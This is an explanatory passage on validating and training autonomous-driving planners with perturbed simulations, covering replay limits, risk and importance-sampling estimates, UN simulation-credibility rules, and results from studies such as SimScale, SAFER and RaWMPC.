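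Keeping everything else the same is hard, even in a simulator. The developers reran each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved state, so other vehicles could be in slightly different places when the tested situation began. They used the training data to set limits on these differences. In the test set, 94.6% of the reruns stayed within the limits, short of the 98% target. The developers therefore call the results matched runs, not exact counterfactuals. Of the 2,467 initial situations, 606 passed all the checks. Most of the others failed because they lacked some of the thirteen futures or because the car hadn't carried out the intended manoeuvre correctly.

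One result shows why testers should also repeat the unaltered run. The developers trained a model to predict the outcome of each action and used its predictions to choose which action to take. Its choices scored 0.570 on a combined measure of separation, progress and comfort, compared with 0.536 for always following the expert and 0.611 for the best available choices. But they left an average of 3.3 centimetres less space to other road users than the expert did. The developers could not tell whether this difference mattered, because they had not repeated the expert's drives to measure how much the distance varied by chance.

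The model's predictions were also too imprecise for a cautious planner. The developers had to subtract 7.5 metres from each prediction to be reasonably sure of not overestimating the distance to other road users. With that margin, the software rejected every alternative to the expert's action.

### When replayed traffic stops being valid

Replaying the recorded traffic preserves what really happened, but it assumes that nobody would have responded to the ego vehicle's new path. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to about a second after the change, since drivers take roughly that long to notice and react. After that, a replay can include behaviour that the new path would have changed, such as a pedestrian who keeps walking when they would have stopped.

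Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the recording both cars keep going, but the planner under test brakes at 4 metres per second squared. After one second the gap has shrunk by only 2 metres, and the driver behind would barely have begun to react, so the replay is still a good approximation. After 3.2 seconds the replayed car runs into the ego vehicle. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped 5 metres behind it.

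How long replay stays valid depends on which road users affect the result. It stays valid for longer if the important vehicle is parked or its driver can't see the ego vehicle. It can become invalid almost immediately in a merge, where each driver is already watching the other. If a test starts the ego vehicle in a displaced position, the replay also leaves out any responses other drivers would have had time to make to the drift before the test began.

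*Reactive traffic* removes the impossible behaviour but adds an assumption about how people drive. In the braking example, the car behind stops in time if its driver reacts within 1.33 seconds and hits the ego vehicle otherwise. A simulation with a one-second reaction time therefore shows no collision, while one with 1.5 seconds shows a crash. The tester can't tell which would have happened without knowing something about that driver, so the test establishes only the range of reaction times for which the planner would have been safe. Earlier parts of the recording may narrow this range if they show how quickly the same driver responded to something else.

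For the first second or so, replay is the better choice for a claim about a particular episode. When the outcome depends on how the other driver responds later, testers need reactive traffic, and they can make only the weaker claim that the planner would have crashed if the other driver had behaved like the traffic model.

### From failure rates to risk per kilometre

A failure rate on a test set is not a failure rate on the road. To get from one to the other, divide driving into separate kinds of situation. Let fᵢ be the number of times per kilometre that the car meets situation i, and pᵢ the probability that it fails there. Over D kilometres, the car meets the situation fᵢD times on average and fails in fᵢpᵢD of them. Adding up all the situations and dividing by D gives

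risk per km = Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

Suppose a planner fails in 30% of tests in which a van cuts in sharply, and a car meets such a van once every 1,000 kilometres. The risk from this situation is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 failures per kilometre, or about one every 3,300 kilometres. If the cut-in happens once every 10,000 kilometres instead, the risk is 0.00003 failures per kilometre. A tenfold error in the estimated frequency therefore produces a tenfold error in the estimated risk, and running more tests does not correct it.

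A rare failure in a common situation can matter more. If the same planner fails 1% of the time in a situation it meets every 10 kilometres, that adds 0.001 failures per kilometre, more than three times as many as the cut-in. Engineers who looked only at the test results would probably work on the cut-in first.

Frequencies are hard to measure for the situations that perturbed tests are meant to cover. If 10,000 kilometres of recordings contain one sharp cut-in, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about once in 400,000 kilometres to once in 1,800. For recovery tests, the frequency also depends on how often the planner drifts off course by itself, so it can't be estimated from recordings of human drivers.

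The failure probability has to use the same definition of the situation. If most real cut-ins leave a 15-metre gap and the tests all leave 5 metres, the 30% applies only to the closest cut-ins. Attacks that software chose because they make the planner crash are an even worse basis for the estimate, since their high collision rates partly measure how well the search worked. The sum also leaves out anything that nobody tested. *BranchDrive* began with 38 scenario types, and only nine remained after its checks.

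### Importance sampling

Even when engineers know how often each situation occurs, drawing tests at random from ordinary traffic would waste nearly all of them on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for it. If situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the tests, each failure counts with a weight of

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

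and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one lane change in 1,000 by another vehicle is a sharp cut-in. Engineers run 500 tests with sharp cut-ins and 500 with ordinary lane changes. Each sharp cut-in has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary lane change has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If the planner fails in 150 of the sharp cut-ins and none of the ordinary lane changes, the estimate is 150 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0003 failures per lane change. If the engineers instead drew 1,000 lane changes at random from traffic, they would have about a three in four chance of seeing no failures.

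However, ordinary lane changes carry so much weight that a single failure among them would raise the estimate from 0.0003 to 0.0023. The method is efficient only if the engineers are right about where the failures are, and it can't correct for situations the tests never include.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to reveal a failure. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding the simulated vehicles to what it perceived. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in simulated normal traffic. The weights make the estimate unbiased only relative to the researchers' model of normal traffic. If that model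 makes sharp cut-ins ten times too rare, the estimated risk from them will be ten times too low.

Most attack methods for finding collisions don't allow this correction. An optimiser that searches for the worst path doesn't draw it with a known probability q(x), so there is nothing to divide by. Random displacement from a known distribution provides q(x), but engineers still need p(x), the path's probability in real driving.

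### What 300 tests without a failure prove

If a planner's true failure rate is r, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 tests,

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.0099

A planner that passes all 300 tests could still fail about 1% of the time. The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

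The bound holds only for the distribution from which the engineers drew the tests. If they tested sharp cut-ins that occur once every 1,000 kilometres, the planner may still fail in such a cut-in once every 100,000 kilometres, and the tests provide no bound on failures at junctions or in snow. If every test started with the car within half a metre of the lane centre, the tests also provide no bound for a car that is a metre off.

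The tests also have to be independent. Thirteen futures for each of 23 situations add up to 299 tests, but a planner that handles one future in a situation well will often handle the other twelve. If all thirteen always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 23 tests, and the upper bound is 12%. *BranchDrive* therefore treats each situation as one sample. Engineers who have adjusted a planner until it passes a fixed set of tests can't use the bound at all, because those tests are no longer a random sample.

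### What UN rules require of a simulation

International rules now require manufacturers to show that a simulation is credible before they rely on it. In June 2026, the vehicle regulation forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules for automated driving systems. Many governments outside Europe also take part in the forum. According to UN News (2026), test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria.

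There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 applies to members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member starts its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

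Much of the credibility requirement concerns documentation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a June amendment to the global regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* gives a longer list from the draft, including the toolchain's assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimated numerical errors, and an explanation of any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in stressing simulation's importance.

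For a perturbed test, a manufacturer might have to state the largest offset at which it had compared rendered images with real ones, and the speed above which its vehicle model no longer describes the tyres accurately. A failure outside those limits could still give engineers a reason to investigate, but it would be weak evidence in an approval decision. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, available on GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's results, but the Commission similarly expects these tests to stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain.

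The UN's earlier regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, covers systems where a human remains responsible for the car. It has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains used for simulation.

To win approval, a manufacturer must submit a *safety case* as well as a credible simulation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. According to a report on the forum's March meeting in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore use perturbed tests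 to support its argument, but has to justify what it concludes from them.

Monitoring can later show whether a predicted failure rate was realistic. Crashes are too rare to give a quick answer, so regulators are also looking at near misses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in recorded driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Near misses can therefore give an early warning, although converting them into a crash rate requires another assumption.

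At a meeting in October 2026, the Commission listed parts of the testing rules that need further work, including how to generate evidence for a safety case. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, whose failures are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause. It proposed that governments first identify the issues specific to these systems and then decide whether to amend the rules.

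## Training on perturbed driving and how it can do harm

When a perturbed test exposes a weakness, developers can try to fix it by training the system on the same altered paths. Whether this helps depends mainly on the labels, which specify how the system should interpret each path.

### One drift, four labels

Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 0.8 metres from a kerb. Software bends the car's path to the right, so that it is 0.4 metres from the kerb after one second and has a wheel 0.2 metres over it after two. Developers can use the altered path in four ways.

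| Use | What the system receives | What it has to produce | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the drift | The view at the start | The path over the kerb | To drive over the kerb |
| Pair it with a recovery | The view after one second, with the drift as the car's history | A path back to the lane centre | To steer back |
| Mark it as bad | The view at the start and the whole drift | A score of zero for leaving the road | To rank this path below others |
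| Learn its consequences | The view at the start and the steering commands | What happens next, including the wheel crossing the kerb | Where the steering leads, but not whether that is good |

The basic error is to train a planner to imitate the drift, because an imitation loss rewards it for reproducing a bad target as much as a good one. If one in ten examples of driving beside a kerb ended with the car a metre too far to the right, a planner trained to minimise the average squared error would aim 10 centimetres to the right every time. A planner that proposes several paths would propose the drift about one time in ten. The view at the start of the drift looks like ordinary driving, so the planner would make these mistakes in ordinary driving too.

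The same drift is useful in training when the planner receives it as the car's past motion. If developers cut the altered path after one second, the planner can learn how to respond to the drift. They have to supply a new path from that point, because the rest of the altered one still leads over the kerb. ChauffeurNet's fitted curves always led back to the human's path, but its developers still gave them only a tenth of the normal training weight, so that the planner wouldn't learn to drive in a perturbed way.

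Training can mark a path as bad without supplying a correct one, but this works only if the planner has other paths to choose from, as in the scorers that Li and colleagues trained. A system that learns only the consequences of actions needs a separate rule for which outcomes to avoid.

### SimScale's two pseudo-experts

No human drove from the perturbed positions, so a *pseudo-expert*, an automatic method, has to supply the correct path. Tian and colleagues compared two of them in SimScale, which turns the roughly 100,000 recorded scenes in NAVSIM's training set into simulated ones:

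1. **Choose a drift.** Software starts with 16,384 typical human paths, each four seconds long. It keeps those that end within 20 metres of the human driver's position along the road, within 2 metres to the side and within 20 degrees in heading. It spreads the endpoints over a grid with steps of 5 metres along the road and half a metre across it.
2. **Remove failures.** The drift must score at least 0.8 out of 1 on EPDMS. Software drops any that collide, leave the road or produce unstable images. It checks them against replayed traffic first, because that is cheap, and then runs a sample of the survivors with reactive traffic.
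3. **Find the correct path.** From the end of the drift, the pseudo-expert plans the next four seconds.
4. **Check the answer.** The new path needs full marks on every EPDMS check except progress, where half marks are enough. The progress requirement keeps out paths that are safe only because the car hardly moves.
5. **Render the scene.** Gaussian splatting produces the camera images for the drift and the recovery.

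The planner receives the drift as history and never has to reproduce it. The filters also leave SimScale with no examples of what to do after a wheel has crossed the kerb, or of positions from which the pseudo-expert failed.

The *recovery-based* pseudo-expert searches 103,288 human paths for one that starts with the displaced car's velocity and heading and ends where the recorded human driver was at that time. It picks the path with the smallest total difference from these values. The *planner-based* pseudo-expert is PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that is given the true positions of other road users. It can choose a safe path that doesn't return to the recorded one. Over five rounds of sampling, the recovery-based method produced 147,000 usable scenes and PDM-Closed produced 237,000.

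Tian and colleagues then trained planners on a random mixture of real and simulated scenes. The table gives each planner's best result before and after adding simulated scenes.

| Planner | EPDMS on navhard | EPDMS on navtest |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 → 30.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 38.3 → 46.9 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, V2-99 | 41.9 → 48.0 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

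Every planner improved on both test sets, by up to 8.6 points on navhard and 2.9 on navtest. LTF and DiffusionDrive did best with PDM-Closed's paths. GTRS-Dense, which scores a fixed set of paths, did best when the simulated scenes provided only scores for those paths and no correct path to imitate. It still needed human driving to imitate in the real scenes. When Tian and colleagues trained the V2-99 version on real data alone, removing the human driving lowered its score from 41.9 to 38.8.

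Reactive traffic mattered more than the number of scenes. The two versions of GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 and 46.7 when trained on 120,000 scenes with reactive traffic, and 43.7 and 45.6 when trained on 141,000 scenes in which other vehicles replayed their recorded motion.

### What SimScale made worse

Adding more recovery-based labels soon stopped helping. These labels always lead back to the same human drive, so a planner learns nearly the same thing from several drifts in one scene. Tian and colleagues found that adding more could even lower the score, which they attribute to accumulated flaws in the rendered images. PDM-Closed's paths gave every planner a higher final score, although the recovery-based labels worked better for the largest planner when there were few simulated scenes.

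Adding more of PDM-Closed's paths could also do harm. LTF's score levelled off and began to fall once there was as much simulated data as real data, while DiffusionDrive kept improving. The two planners are about the same size, but LTF outputs a single path and DiffusionDrive can propose several.

The overall scores also hide some losses. These are LTF's results from the perturbed starting positions in navhard's Stage 2:

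| LTF's training data | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Comfort between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes only | 79.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 70.6 |
| With recovery-based paths | 88.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| With PDM-Closed's paths | 85.5 | 66.9 | 93.0 | 42.9 |

When trained on PDM-Closed's paths, LTF drove farther and collided less but left the road more often, even though the test used exactly the positions that the training was meant to prepare it for. Training on recovery-based paths made LTF slower but improved its scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. However, DiffusionDrive's drivable-area score fell from 72.8 to 67.7 when it was trained on the same kind of path.

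Successive plans became much less consistent with each other under both kinds of label. Tian and colleagues attribute some of the loss of comfort to PDM-Closed, which itself scores only 25.4 on this check in Stage 2. That can't be the whole explanation, because LTF lost nearly as much with recovery-based paths. The check has a weight of only 2 in 16, so a fall of 28 points lowers the weighted part of the score by about 3.5 and is easy to miss in the total.

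### Keeping the bad path and correcting it

SimScale discards the failures, but a system meant to recognise bad paths needs them in its training data. Yang and colleagues trained a driving model, built on a small vision-language model, to evaluate and correct its own plans. The model first proposes a rough path and answers six yes-or-no questions about collisions, speed, direction, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. It then writes a short correction, such as reducing speed to zero, and produces a new path.

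The training data contain 2.0 million of the model's own rough paths and 10.9 million perturbed ones, all paired with automatic corrections. Software compares each path with the expert's route and checks whether the car would overlap anything nearby. The model always receives the bad path as an input and has to produce the criticism and a better path.

If every path in training had a fault, the critic would learn to change every plan it received. Yang and colleagues therefore mixed in 15% unperturbed expert paths, which need almost no correction, alongside the model's own paths.

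Training the critic on perturbed paths helped slightly. The model completed 70.6% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without a critic and 72.3% with a critic trained without the perturbed paths. Adding those paths to the critic's training raised the completion rate to 73.3%, a gain of about two routes. Each rate is an average of three runs, which varied by less than half a point for the two critics, so the gain is probably real, but the overall driving score hardly changed (87.97 to 88.02).

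A critic trained on millions of bad paths still couldn't repair every bad path. On 44 of the hardest routes, the success rate was 72.7%, but it fell to 62.8% when Yang and colleagues added large random errors to the rough paths. Repeating the criticism didn't reliably help, since a second pass gained one route and a third pass lost two.

### Expert labels on staged failures

*SAFER* uses the same failures for several purposes. Its CARLA data contain 22 million steps, or about 610 hours of driving. Nearly half come from 13 partly trained drivers, saved at different points in training, that make mistakes typical of their level. Software also adds the random errors and reversed decisions described earlier. It delays braking only if the expert could still stop afterwards, so that a correct response exists.

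The part of the system that proposes actions imitates only what the expert would have done at each step. The world model learns from what the car actually did, because it has to predict the consequences of mistakes. A third part learns to estimate collision risk from the recorded crashes. The weaker drivers supplied 28,629 of these crashes in 10 million steps, about 17 times as many as the expert had in the same amount of driving.

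The planner imagines the result of 135 possible action sequences, favours the best ones and repeats the search once. The developers tested it on 76 CARLA routes, adding one component at a time:

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Episodes that ended with the car stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert's answers | 0.65 | 19.5 | 14.9% |
| Planning with the world model | 0.62 | 20.6 | 7.0% |
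| With the collision-risk estimate | 0.70 | 12.7 | 4.8% |
| After further learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 | 6.6% |
| After retraining with extra pedestrian scenes | 0.80 | 5.5 | 11.0% |

Planning with the world model didn't clearly help until the planner also used the risk estimate, which was learned from the recorded collisions. But all five versions trained on staged failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed. It's also unclear how much the expert's action and value labels helped. DreamerV3, an established world-model method, learned from the same recorded driving without them and scored 0.82, not significantly different from *SAFER*'s 0.80.

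The risk estimate also missed most of the finished system's own crashes. On recorded collisions from the training data, it gave a crash probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases during the last second before impact. Before the finished system's own collisions, it did so in only about 5% of cases. Part of the reason is that a planner selects plans that look safe. Suppose ten plans each have a true collision risk of 10%, but the estimates range from 2% to 18%. The planner picks the one estimated at 2%, so it carries out a plan whose risk it has underestimated. Staging more failures can reduce the errors in the estimates, but the planner will still tend to select plans whose risk is underestimated.

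### Risky actions without an expert

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, went further and removed the expert's answers. Their system, RaWMPC, learns in simulation and deliberately carries out some actions that it predicts will end badly. At each stage of training, it draws 50 action sequences, predicts their consequences and ranks them from best to worst. It then executes a random sequence, one of the five best or one of the five worst. By the end of training, it chooses one of the five worst 30% of the time.

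The cost of a sequence is

C = Σₖ ηₖ (−Dₖ + Σⱼ λⱼ Eⱼₖ)

Dₖ is the progress towards the destination in step k, and Eⱼₖ is the predicted probability of violation j. The weight λⱼ is 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 30 for a collision, and ηₖ gives later steps less influence.

Once the world model can predict these outcomes, it is used to train a smaller network to propose good actions. The smaller network learns to reproduce only the best-scoring action sequence. Poorly scoring sequences serve as negative examples, which push its proposals away from similar actions.

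Sun and colleagues removed the bad actions from each part of the training in turn:

| Training | Driving score on Bench2Drive | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete RaWMPC | 88.3 | 70.5% |
| World model practises only random and cheap actions | 83.9 | 61.7% |
| Proposal network sees only good actions | 83.7 | 66.5% |
| Proposal network imitates an expert instead | 86.8 | 68.3% |

This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that failures are worth keeping in the training data. Leaving the bad actions out of the world model's training reduced the number of completed routes by about 19 out of 220. The choice of bad actions also mattered, since training with purely random ones lowered the share of completed routes to 46.8%. Sun and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be partly due to chance.

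### Training inside a simulator at comma.ai

Goff and colleagues let the planner make its own mistakes instead of choosing them in advance. The planner drives in a simulator built from real recordings, and a second model supplies the correct path from wherever the planner ends up. The second model also receives a short stretch of the recording from several seconds later, so it can plan a way back to where the human driver went. Without this future segment, the second model did not steer back from bad positions.

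Goff and colleagues built two simulators. The simpler one warps recorded images to fit the car's new position, using an estimated distance for every pixel. The warping leaves smears and holes that grow with the car's distance from its recorded position. They found that the planner used these flaws to predict its next action.

This shortcut works in training because the flaws in the image predict the correct steering. When the simulated car is a metre to the left, the image has a characteristic pattern of smears, and the correct response is nearly always to steer right. A network can learn to steer by the smears and ignore the lane markings. When a real car drifts a metre to the left, its camera images have no smears, so the planner may fail to steer back even though it did so perfectly in training.

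The second simulator is a world model that generates each image, so its flaws are less directly tied to the offset, but it introduces other errors. When Goff and colleagues set it to move the car half a metre sideways, the car in the video moved less than that. The world model also receives the recorded future as input, and in one example it turned a traffic light green to match it. Labels based on that future may therefore train the planner to act before the images show a reason to.

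Planners trained in either simulator recovered in all 24 MetaDrive scenarios described earlier, where the images contain none of these smears, so the shortcut had not completely replaced genuine steering cues. The planner's design may have helped. A separate network summarizes each image and stays fixed while the planner learns in the simulator, which leaves less opportunity to learn new image cues.

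### Signs and safeguards

Each of these harms can go unnoticed if developers look only at the average score, but each also has a specific sign.

| Harm | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Copied bad driving | The planner drifts or brakes without cause on ordinary recordings, where it didn't before | Use bad driving only as an input, a contrast or a consequence; check every target path |
| Clues in the motion history | The response changes when testers replace the history but keep the image | Hide the history in some examples; include sideways movement that needs no correction |
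| Learned rendering artefacts | The planner recovers in rendered images but not in real images from an off-centre camera | Limit the offset; render undisturbed driving too |
| Excessive caution | Fewer collisions, but more stops, false alarms or unfinished routes | Include close passes that are safe; require progress |
| Conflicting labels | More perturbed data lowers the score, or plans change from moment to moment | Use a planner that can represent several answers; vary the share of perturbed data |

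**Copied bad driving.** *SAFER* and RaWMPC are designed to avoid copying bad driving, so they don't measure how much damage it would do. World models can copy it too, so ReSim never hid the path in its hazardous clips. A pseudo-expert can also have faults of its own, and a filter removes only the faults it measures. SimScale's filter requires a perfect comfort score, but LTF's plans still became less consistent.

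In a set of recoveries, a sideways movement is nearly always followed by a movement back. A planner can learn this pattern from the motion history alone, and would then abandon a lane change halfway through. ChauffeurNet erased the history in half of its training examples, partly for this kind of reason. Adding intended lane changes to the data addresses the problem more directly, because the same history then has two correct continuations, and the planner needs the scene and the route to choose between them.

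Networks that estimate risk can pick up a similar clue. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, and *SAFER* found that a network could learn to treat braking as a sign of an imminent crash. To counter this, *SAFER* made a copy of each action sequence with harder braking and penalised the network whenever it rated the copy as riskier than the original. *SAFER* turned this penalty off in MetaDrive while the system learned from its own driving, because the other vehicles there replay their recorded motion and can run into a slowing car.

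**Learned rendering artefacts.** SimScale's mixture has the same weakness as comma.ai's simulator. Its real images come from normal driving, and nearly all of its rendered ones come from a car that has left the recorded path, so a rendered look is a clue that the car needs to recover. Rendering some scenes from the recorded path as well would weaken the clue. Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of image quality by comparing equal amounts of simulated data from good and poor reconstructions. The good ones gave higher scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points, but even the poor ones were better than no simulated data.

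Training on perturbed scenes can make a car too cautious. *SAFER*'s last round of training added scenes in which pedestrians step in front of the car. Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third, but the share of episodes that ended with the car stuck rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, and the car completed 89% of routes instead of 93%. The overall score rose, but the increase could be due to chance. Training on attacks generated by simple rules had a similar effect in the CAT experiments described earlier.

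RaWMPC shows how such caution can arise. It predicted 99% of pedestrian collisions, but only 52% of its collision predictions were correct. Collisions have a weight of 30, so a predicted probability of 5% adds 1.5 to the cost of a step, which outweighs a metre of progress. A few false alarms could therefore stop the car. RaWMPC's efficiency score on Bench2Drive was still slightly above that of its closest competitor, but each of the benchmark's short routes contains a planned hazard, whereas most alarms on an ordinary drive would be false.

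Training on perturbed data doesn't always make a planner overly cautious. The smaller version of GTRS-Dense drove very slowly at first, but its Stage 2 progress score rose from 55.9 to 80.2 after it trained on SimScale's scenes.

**Conflicting labels.** Tian and colleagues attribute LTF's decline to the growing variety of correct paths for each real scene. Suppose a van is parked 20 metres ahead. The label for one starting position is to move 2.4 metres left and travel 40 metres, but the label for a nearly identical position is to stop after 15 metres. The path halfway between them moves 1.2 metres left and travels 27.5 metres, which hits the van. A planner that outputs a single path tends towards such compromises, whereas one that can propose several paths can include both labelled ones.

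Training on scores avoids some of the conflict because both paths can receive the maximum score. That may be why GTRS-Dense did slightly better when the simulated scenes had no single correct path. For planners that need a single correct path, developers can train with increasing proportions of perturbed data and stop when results on real recordings get worse.

### When the test resembles the training data

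SimScale's gains on navhard may partly come from training data that resembles the test. SimScale and navhard's Stage 2 both use images rendered with Gaussian splatting, and their starting positions have the same spacing and the same limits on sideways offset and heading. SimScale also selects its correct paths with EPDMS, the score used in the test. However, the training scenes come from separate recordings, so the planners were not trained on the test scenes.

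The results on real images are evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. All the images in navtest are real, and every planner improved there by 0.8 to 2.9 points. Human drivers score 90.3 on the same scenes, so LTF closed about a third of its gap to them. Navhard's Stage 1 also uses real images:

| Planner | Gain in Stage 1, real images | Gain in Stage 2, rendered images |
|---|---|---|
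| LTF | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, V2-99 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

All four planners gain more on the rendered images used in Stage 2. Familiarity with rendered images could explain this, but so could learning to recover, because the car also starts Stage 2 from a perturbed position. Training another version on rendered images from the recorded path, without any drift, would help separate the two explanations. If its Stage 2 score rose by nearly as much, most of the gain would come from familiarity with the renderer.

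*SAFER* shows that the benefit of training can also depend on location. Learning from its own driving raised the system's driving score by 0.07 on routes in the four CARLA towns where it had practised, but brought no improvement in two towns that supplied no training data. Testing only in the practice towns would have made the improvement look general.

Developers should therefore use different generators and different scenes for training and testing. If Gaussian splatting produced the training images, the test should include images from another kind of simulator and from real off-centre cameras. Splitting the scenes by street or town is safer than splitting them by recording, because two recordings can show the same junction. Developers should also create the test perturbations differently and score the results with at least one measure that was not used to choose the training labels.
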